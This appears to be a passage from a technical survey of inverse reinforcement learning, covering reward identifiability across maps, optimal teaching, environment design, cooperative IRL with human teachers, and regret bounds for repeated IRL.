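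When feedback is scarce, demonstrations narrow the set of feasible rewards the most. On a small grid with two reward weights, the researchers drew random sets of 1 to 20 queries, with 100 sets for each size and type, and measured the fraction of the disc that remained feasible. At five queries, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A single demonstration reduced the disc to a thin wedge. Comparisons left a wide wedge at first, but it narrowed steadily and was almost as small as the region left by demonstrations at 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off at larger regions because new queries kept cutting the disc in similar directions.

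A smaller region does not always mean lower regret. In the group's 2025 grid world, corrections led to lower regret than comparisons, although here they left the larger region at every budget. Comparisons between random trajectories rule out many rewards, but not necessarily the ones that would make the machine act badly.

### What a single map cannot teach

If the lessons covered the teacher's whole policy, ambiguity about the reward does no harm on the map where they took place. Every reward in the feasible region then leads the learner to the teacher's policy, except for weights that make actions tie. Brown and Niekum use this result to decide when a teacher can stop. On another map, two rewards from the same region may lead to different routes.

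Larian and colleagues prove that more feedback on the same map may not help. For a map Mₖ, let Vₖ be the span of all the feature differences between its trajectories, meaning every direction that can be built by adding and scaling those differences. Let W(Mₖ) be the set of weights consistent with all the error-free feedback that anyone could give on that map. The theorem is:

if V₁ ⊊ span(V₁ ∪ V₂), there is a w ≠ w* with w ∈ W(M₁) and w ∉ W(M₂)

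where w* is the true weight vector. In words, suppose trajectories on map 2 differ in some direction in which trajectories on map 1 never do. Then at least one wrong reward agrees with all possible feedback on map 1 but gets a ranking wrong on map 2. The proof constructs such a reward:

1. Take a feature difference from map 2 that lies outside V₁, and subtract the part of it that lies within V₁. The remainder, u, is at right angles to every feature difference on map 1.
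2. Add a multiple of u to the true weights. Since u · ΔΦ = 0 for every pair of trajectories on map 1, no ranking there changes, and w* + εu is consistent with all the feedback for any ε.
3. Find a true preference on map 2, with feature difference ΔΦ′, for which u · ΔΦ′ is not zero. Reverse the sign of u if necessary to make it negative.
4. Choose ε larger than w* · ΔΦ′ / |u · ΔΦ′|. The new weights now reverse that preference.

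Suppose a driver's reward is −1 per minute and −2 per toll, and map 1 has no toll roads. Trips on map 1 differ only in minutes, so u points along the toll weight. Map 2 offers a free road that takes 7 minutes and a toll road that takes 6, with true rewards of −7 and −8. By the formula in step 4, the learner picks the worse road when ε > 1. With ε = 1.5, it believes the reward per toll is −0.5, values the toll road at −6.5 and takes it, for a regret of 1. Map 1 would be just as uninformative about tolls if every trip on it passed through exactly one, because only differences between trips matter.

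The theorem guarantees that the machine will reverse at least one preference, but it may still take the best route if that preference is between two poor trajectories or two trips from different starts. The theorem covers all four types of feedback, so switching from demonstrations to comparisons does not avoid the problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) likewise finds that several rewards can fit infinite data equally well, whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons.

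The 2026 study illustrates the problem with two small grids that share a reward but differ in the layout of white and grey cells and the position of the final cell. Every reward that fits all the optimal demonstrations on map 1 also fits those on map 2, but some rewards that fit map 2 do not fit map 1. Lessons therefore carry over from map 1 to map 2, but may not carry over in the other direction.

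This problem is milder than the one in the theorem. Both feasible regions are wedges with two boundaries, so trajectories on each map already differ in both directions. Map 2 leaves more ambiguity because its decisions are less finely balanced. A detour that is obviously worth taking limits the penalty for grey cells less tightly than one that is only just worth taking. More types of feedback on map 2 could narrow this ambiguity, since comparisons can rank trajectories that no optimal demonstration contains.

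Larian and colleagues then sampled 200 two-by-three layouts, 40 for each number of grey cells from one to five, and computed the region of rewards consistent with all the optimal demonstrations in each. In some layouts this region was a thin wedge. In others, typically those with more grey cells, it was much larger. These differences came from the layouts themselves, since the teacher had given every optimal demonstration in each one.

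### How many maps are enough

A few well-designed environments can be enough to identify a reward almost completely. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied a learner that can choose the environments in which it watches an optimal agent. They show that the learner can identify the reward except for its scale and an added constant, since multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant changes no decision. If the learner can set the transition rule freely, the number of environments it needs grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error in each state's reward.

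The method first finds the best and worst states. The learner pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the agent can either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each such environment halves the number of candidates. In each remaining state, the learner then offers the agent a choice between staying and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The agent's choice shows whether its current state is worth more or less than the gamble. By adjusting α, the learner halves the uncertainty about each state's value with each new environment, and one environment can test every state at once. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this takes about 20 environments.

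Someone who can only add walls to a maze has much less control. Amin and Singh tested this case on 10×10 grids where one state had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of many attempts to learn from a single maze misjudged some state's reward by more than 5.

Two environments can be enough to recover the reward if the demonstrator is noisy in a known way. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers a demonstrator who takes better actions more often, according to a fixed exponential rule. The action frequencies then show how much better one action is than another, whereas an optimal demonstrator's choices show only which action is best. If the learner knows these frequencies exactly and the two environments differ sufficiently, it can recover the reward up to a constant. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized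 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how much two environments differ by an angle between the sets of reward changes that are undetectable in each. The learned reward transfers better to a new environment when this angle is larger. Two nearly identical maps have a small angle, so adding the second helps little.

### Choosing the maps and then the lessons

The 2026 teacher cannot design its maps, but it can choose among those it has. Its algorithm is called hierarchical set cover optimal teaching (HSCOT), and it works in three steps:

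1. List every constraint that any available lesson on any training map could supply, and remove duplicates.
2. Select the map that could supply the most constraints on the list, then the map that would add the most new ones, and so on until the selected maps could supply them all.
3. Within the selected maps, pick lessons in the same way until they cover the whole list.

Finding the smallest possible selection is computationally hard, so the algorithm picks the best next choice at each step. It prioritises using few maps over using few lessons. The teacher does not see the held-out maps, but they come from the same distribution as the training maps, so lessons that cover the training maps should also work on them.

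Larian and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulated worlds. One was a 6×6 grid with a random reward and random features. The other was a lava grid with four features. Their true weights were −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for standing on lava, −2 for being next to lava and −0.05 for each step. Each world had 50 layouts, ten of them held out. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, with new layouts and new feedback each time. The baseline was a uniform teacher, which gave the same number of lessons but picked them at random across the training maps.

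In the 6×6 grid, held-out regret fell to zero with every type of feedback when the teacher chose the lessons, but remained substantial with every type when lessons were picked uniformly at random. Well-chosen comparisons therefore led to lower regret than randomly chosen demonstrations, even though each demonstration contains many more constraints. In the lava grid, chosen lessons brought regret to zero or close to it, while random lessons again left some regret with every type of feedback. Combining demonstrations with a second type of feedback also gave near-zero regret in both worlds when the teacher chose the lessons. The researchers did not normalise regret, so its size cannot be compared between the two worlds.

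The table gives the average number of maps on which each teacher gave lessons.

| Feedback | 6×6 grid, chosen | 6×6 grid, uniform | Lava grid, chosen | Lava grid, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The uniform teacher used slightly more maps than the choosing teacher and still did worse, so the number of maps does not explain the result. The choosing teacher's lessons covered the whole list of constraints, as the algorithm requires, while the uniform teacher's covered only a small fraction. However, because the uniform teacher picked both its maps and its lessons at random, the experiment can't separate the effect of better maps from the effect of better lessons on those maps.

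Emergency stops were the weakest type of feedback, even when the teaching examples were chosen deliberately. On the lava grid, mean regret over all 50 layouts was zero for demonstrations, comparisons and corrections but 0.188 for stops. With stops, regret was high even on some of the training maps, so covering everything that stops can reveal does not always lead to low regret.

In the lava grid, though, stops beat comparisons under uniform teaching. Larian and colleagues attribute this to people halting the machine just before it enters lava, so that most stops give information about lava, the feature with by far the largest weight. Two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch, so many comparisons give no information about that feature.

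The table suggests a second reason. The uniform teacher probably gave about twice as many stops as comparisons, because the researchers matched the number of lessons between the two teachers but apparently not between types of feedback. A teacher who picks among 40 training maps at random needs about 19 lessons to reach 15 different maps, but only about nine to reach 7.9.

The results depend on an ideal teacher that knows the true reward, never makes a mistake, and can work out in advance what every possible lesson would reveal. The reward is also exactly linear in features that the learner can measure. The same maximum-margin IRL algorithm recovers the reward from all four types of feedback, so the study compares the data each type provides and does not test standard IRL against a separate algorithm for learning from feedback.

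### When the learner has to choose the maps

A real teacher cannot list every constraint in this way, but the learner can instead choose the maps and ask for a demonstration on each. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the learner finds the policy for each map with the lowest regret averaged over its posterior. It then requests a demonstration on the map where this lowest average regret is highest. A map on which no policy could do well ranks low under this rule, because regret is small when even the best policy earns little.

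One test of the rule used a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the learner could move the walls. The simulated expert always walked to the nearest goal. When the maze stayed the same, the learner found only that goal, however many demonstrations it saw. Randomly placed walls did not reveal all three goals either, and sometimes blocked the expert completely. When the learner chose the mazes, it located all three goals and nearly all of the lava in three rounds of two demonstrations each.

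Kleine Buening and colleagues also compared chosen and random environments in tasks with continuous movement: a maze and three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer) whose bodies and gravity changed between environments. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The table shows the average score on ten unseen environments, where 100 is the expert's level and 0 is a random policy's. If the expert is optimal, a score of 71 corresponds to a normalised regret of 0.29.

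| Task | IRL, chosen environments | IRL, random environments | IRL, one environment | Behaviour cloning, one environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Learning from several environments was better than learning from one, although in the maze random environments gave almost no advantage. Choosing the environments deliberately helped in the maze and with Swimmer, but random choices scored slightly higher with Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the standard errors were as large as 13 points. Contrary to the usual argument for learning a reward, a copied policy transferred better than any learned reward with Swimmer, because the changes to its body and gravity hardly affected which movements worked.

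In November 2026, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues proposed a different rule in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner requests a demonstration wherever one is expected to give the most information about parts of the reward that are still poorly estimated. At first, the learner tried each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, but in their experiments it usually did better without this warm-up. In a set of 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations chosen by the rule achieved the same worst-case regret as 100 spread evenly over the mazes.

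The learner often chose mazes in which every goal was out of reach. The simulated expert acted randomly when no action was better than another. By wandering evenly around an open maze, it showed that none of the squares it could reach was worth more than the others. A human demonstrator might give up in such a maze, so this part of the advantage may not carry over to people.

Careful selection of training environments matters more when the available ones are unevenly varied. Villin and colleagues tested this on small, randomly generated decision processes, with ten training environments, 100 demonstrations and 1,000 unseen environments. When all the training environments differed from one another to a similar degree, letting the learner choose among them gave a worst-case regret of 0.029, compared with 0.032 for taking them in turn and 0.182 for using only one, so variety accounted for nearly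 all the improvement. When some were near-duplicates and others were unusual, the figures were 0.126, 0.196 and 0.244, in the same order.

The regret stayed higher with the uneven set even after good choices. Villin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret in a new environment that is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second depends on how strongly the best policy in the new environment responds to parts of the reward that none of the training environments reveals. The second term is zero if the training environments reveal everything that matters in the new one. Otherwise, more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it, and the learner needs another training environment in which the missing part of the reward affects what the expert does.

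## Grid navigation with a person who teaches and a machine that acts

The learners in the previous section could choose where to watch an expert, but the expert still performed each task as though nobody were learning from it. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that an expert who works this way leaves out much of what they could teach. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows a robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. A person who wanted the robot to learn would show it both, and might let it practise under guidance even if the first few cups were undrinkable. Standard IRL would treat such lessons as inefficient attempts to make coffee.

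### A game with one shared reward

Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (cooperative IRL), is a game for a person and a robot. Both players receive the same reward:

R(s, a(H), a(R); θ)

Here s is the state, a(H) and a(R) are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching the person. Because both receive the same reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although the game has no explicit rule for either.

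The shared reward also avoids a confusion in simpler accounts of IRL. A robot that adopted a coffee drinker's inferred reward function as its own would try to drink coffee, whereas the robot in the game tries to get coffee for the person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that both players can act optimally by considering only the current state and the robot's belief about θ, rather than everything that has happened so far. The game then reduces to a planning problem for one agent with incomplete information, which is exponentially easier than the general two-player problem but can still be very hard to solve. The solution assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their strategies in advance, which is unrealistic.

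To compare the game with standard IRL, the researchers split it into a learning phase, when the person demonstrates, and a deployment phase, when the robot acts alone. Suppose the person earns as much reward as possible during the demonstration and ignores its effect on the robot's beliefs. The robot's best response is then to infer θ by standard IRL and maximise reward under the posterior mean. But when the robot does this, the person can sometimes do better by demonstrating differently.

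### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with a small example. A person and a robot make office supplies, and each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If the robot expects a plain expert, the game has three possible outcomes:

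| Person makes | Robot infers | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | θ is below 0.5 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | θ is above 0.5 | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

A plain expert considers only the two items made in the first round, which are worth 2(1 − θ), 1 or 2θ. Making one of each is never better than both alternatives, and it ties with them only when θ is 0.5. A person who considers the robot's response compares the totals in the last column. Making one of each is then best when neither 92θ nor 92(1 − θ) is more than 51, so θ must be between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554.

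At θ = 0.49, for example, a plain expert makes two staples and the robot follows with 90 more, for a total of 46.92. Making one of each reduces the person's first-round contribution by 0.02 but raises the robot's from 45.9 to 50. The robot has no reason to change its response when it realises that the person is teaching, because one of each now means that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, and the average is still 0.5.

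Averaged over all values of θ, the total is 69 with a plain expert and about 69.3 with a teacher. The example therefore proves that ignoring the learner can lower the total, but here the loss is only about 0.4%. Experiments are needed to measure how much teaching helps in a less artificial task.

### Expert and instructive demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues next simulated a robot that learns to navigate a grid. In the learning phase, a simulated person steers the robot from the middle of the grid. In the deployment phase, the robot starts from a random cell and acts alone. The reward is a weighted sum of features. Each feature is strongest at one point on the grid and fades with distance. The robot is given the locations of these points but not the weights, which can be negative.

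Computing the best possible lesson would take too long, so the simulated teacher uses an approximation. It chooses the trajectory ξ with the highest value of

w · Φ(ξ) − η ‖ Φ(w) − Φ(ξ) ‖²

The first term is the reward earned during the demonstration. In the second, Φ(w) is the average feature total that the robot's model predicts for someone with the true weights w. Since the robot uses maximum-entropy IRL, which matches features, it should be able to recover w from a trajectory with features close to Φ(w). The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up for a closer match. Ideally the second term would be the robot's regret, but that takes a lot of computation to calculate for every candidate trajectory.

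The researchers compared this instructive demonstrator with a plain expert on 500 random sets of weights, using either 3 or 10 features. On one map with two rewarding areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where the highest reward was. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas, and the robot's estimate of the whole map improved.

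Across the experiment, instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and brought the learned rewards closer to the true ones. They also reduced the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the trajectories that the two rewards imply. The researchers analysed the three measures separately because they agreed only weakly (α = 0.47). The advantage of instructive demonstrations on the reward and trajectory measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, perhaps because fewer weights are easier to teach.

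The experiment shows that standard IRL learns more from a better teacher, but not that another learning algorithm beats standard IRL, because the robot ran the same IRL algorithm in both conditions. The regret figures leave out the reward that the teacher gave up during the lesson, which would count in the full game. The robot was deployed on the map where it had been taught, so the experiment tested new starting points but not new layouts.

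A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot assumed the demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value of the rationality parameter. At zero, the robot assumes the person moves at random, so it learns nothing. At very high values, it assumes the person follows the single best path, and since many sets of weights share the same best path, the robot cannot distinguish them from a demonstration. At intermediate values, the person can convey how good the second-best area is by how long they spend there. Assuming some noise lowered regret by giving the simulated teacher more ways to convey the weights, even though the teacher never acted at random.

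### A learner that changes the maze

In that experiment the robot only watched during the lesson. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) studied a learner that acts alongside the person from the start, so its behaviour affects what the person can show. Two of the three also worked on the study of chosen mazes and robots described in the previous section.

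At the start of each episode, the learner commits to a policy. The person sees this policy and responds with their own, and both act until the episode ends. The learner then updates its estimate of the reward and picks its next policy. If the learner's job is to unlock doors, each of its policies gives the person a different maze to walk through, but the rewards stay in the same places.

A learner with complete control over the maze could in theory identify the reward from one response, up to scale and an added constant. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove this with an environment in which the person has two actions. The first leads to every state with equal probability. The second subtracts a vector φᵢ from those probabilities when taken in state i. A person who takes the first action in state i reveals that φᵢ · r ≥ 0, where r lists the reward of each state. The researchers choose the vectors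 so that only the true reward and its rescaled or shifted versions satisfy every inequality. Building this environment requires knowing the true reward, so the learner can use the method to check a guess in a single episode but still needs another way to find the reward.

Their practical algorithm for a person who responds optimally works as follows:

1. Turn every response seen so far into linear constraints on the reward.
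2. Pick a reward from a random corner of the feasible reward region.
3. Compute the best joint plan for that reward, and commit to the learner's half of it.

The algorithm does not explore deliberately. If its guess is wrong, it may open the wrong doors, and the person's route through the resulting maze can then rule the guess out. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the average regret per episode tends to zero, provided that the person's response can rule out any guess that leads to a bad joint plan. Their proof gives no rate of convergence, unlike the bounds for long sequences of tasks in the next section.

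The first test used a 7×7 maze in which the person moved a cart and the learner unlocked two of the four doors around the cart at each step. The maze contained rewards of 1, 2 and 3, which disappeared once collected, and only the person knew where they were. A second test used randomly generated decision processes with 200 states. In the standard IRL baseline, the learner saw the person respond only to its first policy, which was random. This is equivalent to watching an expert in one fixed environment.

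When the person responded optimally and the learner saw their complete policy, the interactive learner's regret fell well below that of maximum-margin IRL after a few episodes. In a harder second test, the person made occasional mistakes and the learner saw only one trajectory per episode, about ten steps long on average. More trajectories from the first environment helped a Bayesian IRL learner somewhat, but trajectories from new environments helped much more. The results are averaged over only 5 runs for the first test and 10 for the second.

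The researchers measured the two learners' regret slightly differently. They scored the interactive learner on the policies it followed while learning, so its early mistakes counted. For standard IRL, they scored a policy computed afterwards from the observations, and did not count the regret from the random policy used while the observations were collected. This difference favours standard IRL, so it cannot explain why the interactive learner did better.

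The experiment also omits a more important comparison, with a learner that follows a new random policy in each episode. Without it, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the learner's choices and how much from seeing the person in several environments. The later study of chosen environments included such a control, and deliberate choice beat random choice in only two of its four tasks.

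In both the 2016 experiment and this one, a program took the person's role, and the machine learned only from how that program acted in the task. Neither experiment tested comparisons or corrections.

A machine that acts with an imperfect partner sometimes needs to allow for that partner's mistakes, even when it knows the reward. Suppose the person can collect a reward of 3 immediately or walk to a door with a reward of 1 behind it, and chooses with a rationality parameter of 1. If the learner plans to unlock the door, the person picks the better option 88% of the time and earns 2.76 on average. If the learner commits to keeping it locked, the walk earns nothing, so the person chooses it less often and earns 2.86 on average. But once the person has reached the door, unlocking it is better. Kleine Büning and colleagues use a similar example to prove that there may be no policy that is best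 from every state. In their simulations, a learner that allowed for the person's mistakes earned more than one that did not, especially when the person was less rational.

### Whether real people teach this way

People change their behaviour when they know someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues ran two online experiments with 60 participants each. In the first, participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Those asked to show a partner the reward's location took routes that made the goal clear early more often than those who only had to reach it. For two of the goals, the first group took such routes in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the second group.

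In the second experiment, participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points. Half the participants were only asked to cross the grid. The other half were also told that another person would watch them and then apply the lesson to a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to the demonstrator's bonus. The teaching group walked over more of the safe colours and sometimes went round in loops, returning to earlier positions 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group. A standard IRL algorithm recovered the reward weights more accurately from the teaching group's demonstrations, but Ho and colleagues did not measure regret.

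This supports the predictions that people will teach and that standard IRL benefits when they do. But detours over safe tiles did not reduce a participant's score, and both groups earned about the same number of points, so the experiment did not test whether people will give up reward to teach, as the person with θ = 0.49 does. The participants also believed they were teaching a person, not a robot. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) develops a fuller theory of such demonstrations, in which people plan for how their actions will affect an observer's beliefs as well as the world.

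### Whether the machine should expect to be taught

If people teach, a robot might learn more by interpreting their actions as lessons. Suppose it sees someone keep to the pavement beside a lawn, and initially thinks walking on the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. An expert who was allowed on the grass and was not teaching would be equally likely to use either surface, so a robot that assumes the person is not teaching still gives a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed. A teacher who was allowed on the grass would walk on it to show the robot that it is allowed. A robot that assumes the person is teaching therefore concludes that grass is forbidden, which is a mistake if the person was not thinking about the robot.

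Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, take this example as a starting point and prove that one mistake is worse than the other. Write U(person, robot) for the payoff that the two share. Then

U(teacher, expects teacher) ≥ U(teacher, expects expert) ≥ U(expert, expects expert) ≥ U(expert, expects teacher)

The first and last inequalities hold because the robot does best when its assumption is correct. The middle one holds because a teacher paired with a robot that assumes a plain expert does, by definition, at least as well as a plain expert would. Mistaking a teacher for a plain expert is therefore never worse than the opposite mistake.

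Milli and Dragan then ran both kinds of robot on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment and measured how often each identified the correct one of eight possible reward functions. The robot that expected teaching did no better than the other, even with people who had been asked to teach. One reason is that people vary. The teaching model was a better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach, while the plain expert model was a better fit for 89.7% of those asked just to do the task. This variation accounts for only part of the shortfall, so people must also differ from the model in other ways. A more accurate model of the participants did not help. They show that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want.

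Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the robot that expects the person to teach. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

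Suppose the person wants the low shape, but the robot initially gives this a probability of only 0.2. The person places a block at the side. A plain expert building the tall shape would do the same half the time, so a robot that assumes a plain expert raises the probability to only 1/3. It then places the last block on top, completing the wrong shape. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot's probability for the tall shape rises to 1. The person therefore has no way to get the low shape, however rational the robot assumes they are. The same happens whenever the initial probability of the low shape is below 1/3.

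A robot that expects teaching interprets a block at the side as a request for the low shape, because someone who wanted the tall shape would have put a block on top, which nobody who wanted the low shape would do. The person loses nothing by teaching here, since the tall shape needs both blocks and their order does not matter. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy in games where the person can signal every goal with its own distinct action without losing any reward.

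They also argue that this robot gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong, but their own example shows the drawback of that control. The table gives the expected regret for each pairing when the person wants the low shape with probability 0.2.

| | Robot expects a plain expert | Robot expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts as a plain expert | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Person teaches | 0.4 | 0 |

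The figure is 0.8 because a plain expert who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, which leads the robot to build the low one. The figures match Milli and Dragan's ranking. The robot does well to expect teaching if people know the signals or can learn them from its responses, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test this with human participants.

The choice of human model also matters when the assistant trains with simulated people. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), assistants helped eight models of a person build structures. The assistants trained with models of rational or nearly rational people performed worst across the eight. A later section covers people who do not fit the assumed model.

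### Training the teacher

Another option is to train the person. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, recruited 20 people with no background in robotics. Half practised with augmented-reality guidance on the path, grip and speed of their movements, and the rest practised without it. Both groups then gave new demonstrations without guidance, all of which completed the task. On block-handling tasks, robots that learned from the guided group had success rates averaging 63 percentage points higher. Two months later, with no further training, the guided group's robots still had an advantage of 24 points on an obstacle task and 39 points with unfamiliar fruit. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), by the same researchers, had earlier found that guidance improved robot learning by 89% on the skill people had practised teaching and by 70% on skills they had not.

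The robots in the 2026 study copied actions rather than inferring a reward, which changes what makes a demonstration good. In simulation, varying the path, grip or timing between successful demonstrations reduced the robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average, so the guidance taught people to be consistent. The instructive demonstrator in the 2016 grid experiment helped its robot by visiting places that an efficient expert would skip, but a robot that copies actions would probably learn the detour too.

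## Repeated tasks: what can be proved about regret

The experiments so far measured regret in particular grids, mazes and block-building tasks. A theorem can cover every possible sequence of tasks, as long as the person and the tasks meet its assumptions. Amin and colleagues proved such theorems in 2017 for a setting they call repeated IRL. In this setting, a machine acts for the same person in task after task, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the machine's choice surprises them.

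### A demonstration after each surprise

The reward in each task has two parts. The weights w describe what the person wants in every task, and the machine has to learn them. The task reward Rₜ describes the goal of task t and is given to the machine. In an example from Amin and colleagues, Rₜ rewards a self-driving car for parallel parking, while w covers courtesy to other road users. A car that optimises only Rₜ might park successfully but box in the cars around it.

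In round t, the machine sees the task, including its dynamics, and proposes a policy. Its loss is its regret in that task, counting both parts of the reward. If the loss is at most a tolerance ε, the person says nothing. If it is larger, the person objects, without having to say how large it was, and demonstrates the best policy. Repeated IRL therefore combines the two approaches, since the person both reacts to the machine's behaviour and gives a demonstration.

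The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (an oval region, in as many dimensions as there are weights) that always contains the true weights:

1. Use the centre of the ellipsoid, ŵₜ, as the current estimate, and propose the best policy for ŵₜ and Rₜ.
2. If the person does not object, change nothing.
3. If the person objects, compare the feature counts of the demonstrated policy, μ*, with those of the machine's policy, μ. Keep only the weights v for which (v − ŵₜ) · (μ* − μ) ≥ 0. This cuts the ellipsoid in half through its centre.
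4. Draw the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining half.

The cut never removes the true weights. Under the true weights, the demonstrated policy is better than the machine's by more than ε, but under ŵₜ it is no better, because the machine chose the best policy for ŵₜ. Subtracting the second inequality from the first cancels the task reward and leaves (w − ŵₜ) · (μ* − μ) > ε. The update treats the demonstration as a correction. It records that the person's policy is better than the machine's, but not that it is better than every other policy.

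### Five rounds with one unknown weight

The route example from the first section fits this protocol. Minutes are the known task reward, and c, the cost of a rough stretch, is the unknown weight. Suppose the true value of c is 3, the machine starts with only the bounds 0 and 10, and the person tolerates losses of up to 0.2. In each round, the machine chooses between a paved road and a faster road with one rough stretch, and it takes the rough road if the minutes saved exceed its estimate of c. With one unknown weight, the ellipsoid is an interval.

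| Round | Minutes saved by rough road | Estimate of c | Machine takes | Better road | Loss | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | Rough | Rough | 0 | 0 to 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | Paved | Rough | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | Rough | Paved | 0.1 | 0 to 5 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.5 | Rough | Paved | 0.4 | 2.5 to 5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.75 | Paved | Rough | 0.5 | 2.5 to 3.75 |

The person objects in rounds 2, 4 and 5. In round 3 the machine takes the wrong road, but the loss is too small for the person to object, so the machine learns nothing. The demonstration in round 2 shows that c is below 4, yet the algorithm cuts the interval only at 5, because its guarantee relies on cuts through the centre.

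After round 5 the estimate is 3.125. The regret from a wrong choice is now at most 0.125, so the machine will never surprise the person again. No sequence of such tasks could have caused more than five surprises. Each surprise halves the interval, so after five the estimate must be within 0.2 of the truth.

### How many surprises there can be

With more weights, each surprise tells the machine less. For d weights, the volume of the ellipsoid shrinks by a factor of at least exp( 1/(2(d + 1)) ) per surprise. With ten weights, a surprise may remove as little as 4.4% of the volume. The shrinking has to stop, however, because no cut removes weights within ε/2 of the true ones. Amin and colleagues conclude that the number of surprises is at most

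2d(d + 1) ln( 4√d / ε )

Here each weight lies between −1 and 1, and the feature counts are scaled so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 48 surprises for two weights and about 1,065 for ten. The limit does not depend on the number of tasks, and it holds even if an adversary picks them to cause as many surprises as possible.

They also prove that an adversary can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). The adversary tests one weight at a time and sets the task reward so that the right choice depends on which half of the remaining range contains that weight. In the route example, it would offer a rough road whose saving equals the midpoint of the range. Any learner is wrong about half the time, and each answer halves the range. The upper limit grows with d² and the lower one with d, so the gap between the 2017 limits is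 wide when there are many weights.

If the learner picks the tasks, each demonstration can halve its uncertainty about every state's reward at once, as in Amin and Singh's method from the section on fifty maps. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state worth 0. The learner sets the task reward, instead of the odds of a gamble, to cancel its current guess of the state's reward, so the person's choice shows whether the guess was too high or too low. The number of demonstrations grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error, and does not depend on the number of states. For 100 states with rewards between −1 and 1 and an error of 0.01, seven demonstrations are enough. If an adversary picks the tasks, the upper limit for the same problem is about 164,000 surprises.

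Few machines can choose their own tasks this freely. If the learner can change the task reward but not the environment, it may be unable to learn some weights at all, for the same reason as in the single-environment theorem in the section on fifty maps.

A person usually sees only one run of a policy, and a bad policy can do well in one run by luck. Amin and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the person objects to individual actions that lose more than ε. The person then demonstrates from the state where the machine went wrong, because a demonstration from the start might never reach that state. The machine averages over a batch of these demonstrations before each cut, which raises the limit on the number of mistakes by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

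### From surprises to total regret

A limit on surprises does not limit cumulative regret. If every later trip in the route example offers a rough road that saves 3.1 minutes, the machine will always take the paved road and lose 0.1 each trip. After 1,000 trips it will have lost 100 without the person ever objecting.

More generally, with T tasks, at most M surprises and a loss of at most L on each task, the cumulative regret is at most ML + εT. Setting ε to 1/T keeps the second term at 1, and M then grows only with the logarithm of T. But with 1,000 tasks, the person would have to notice losses as small as 0.001.

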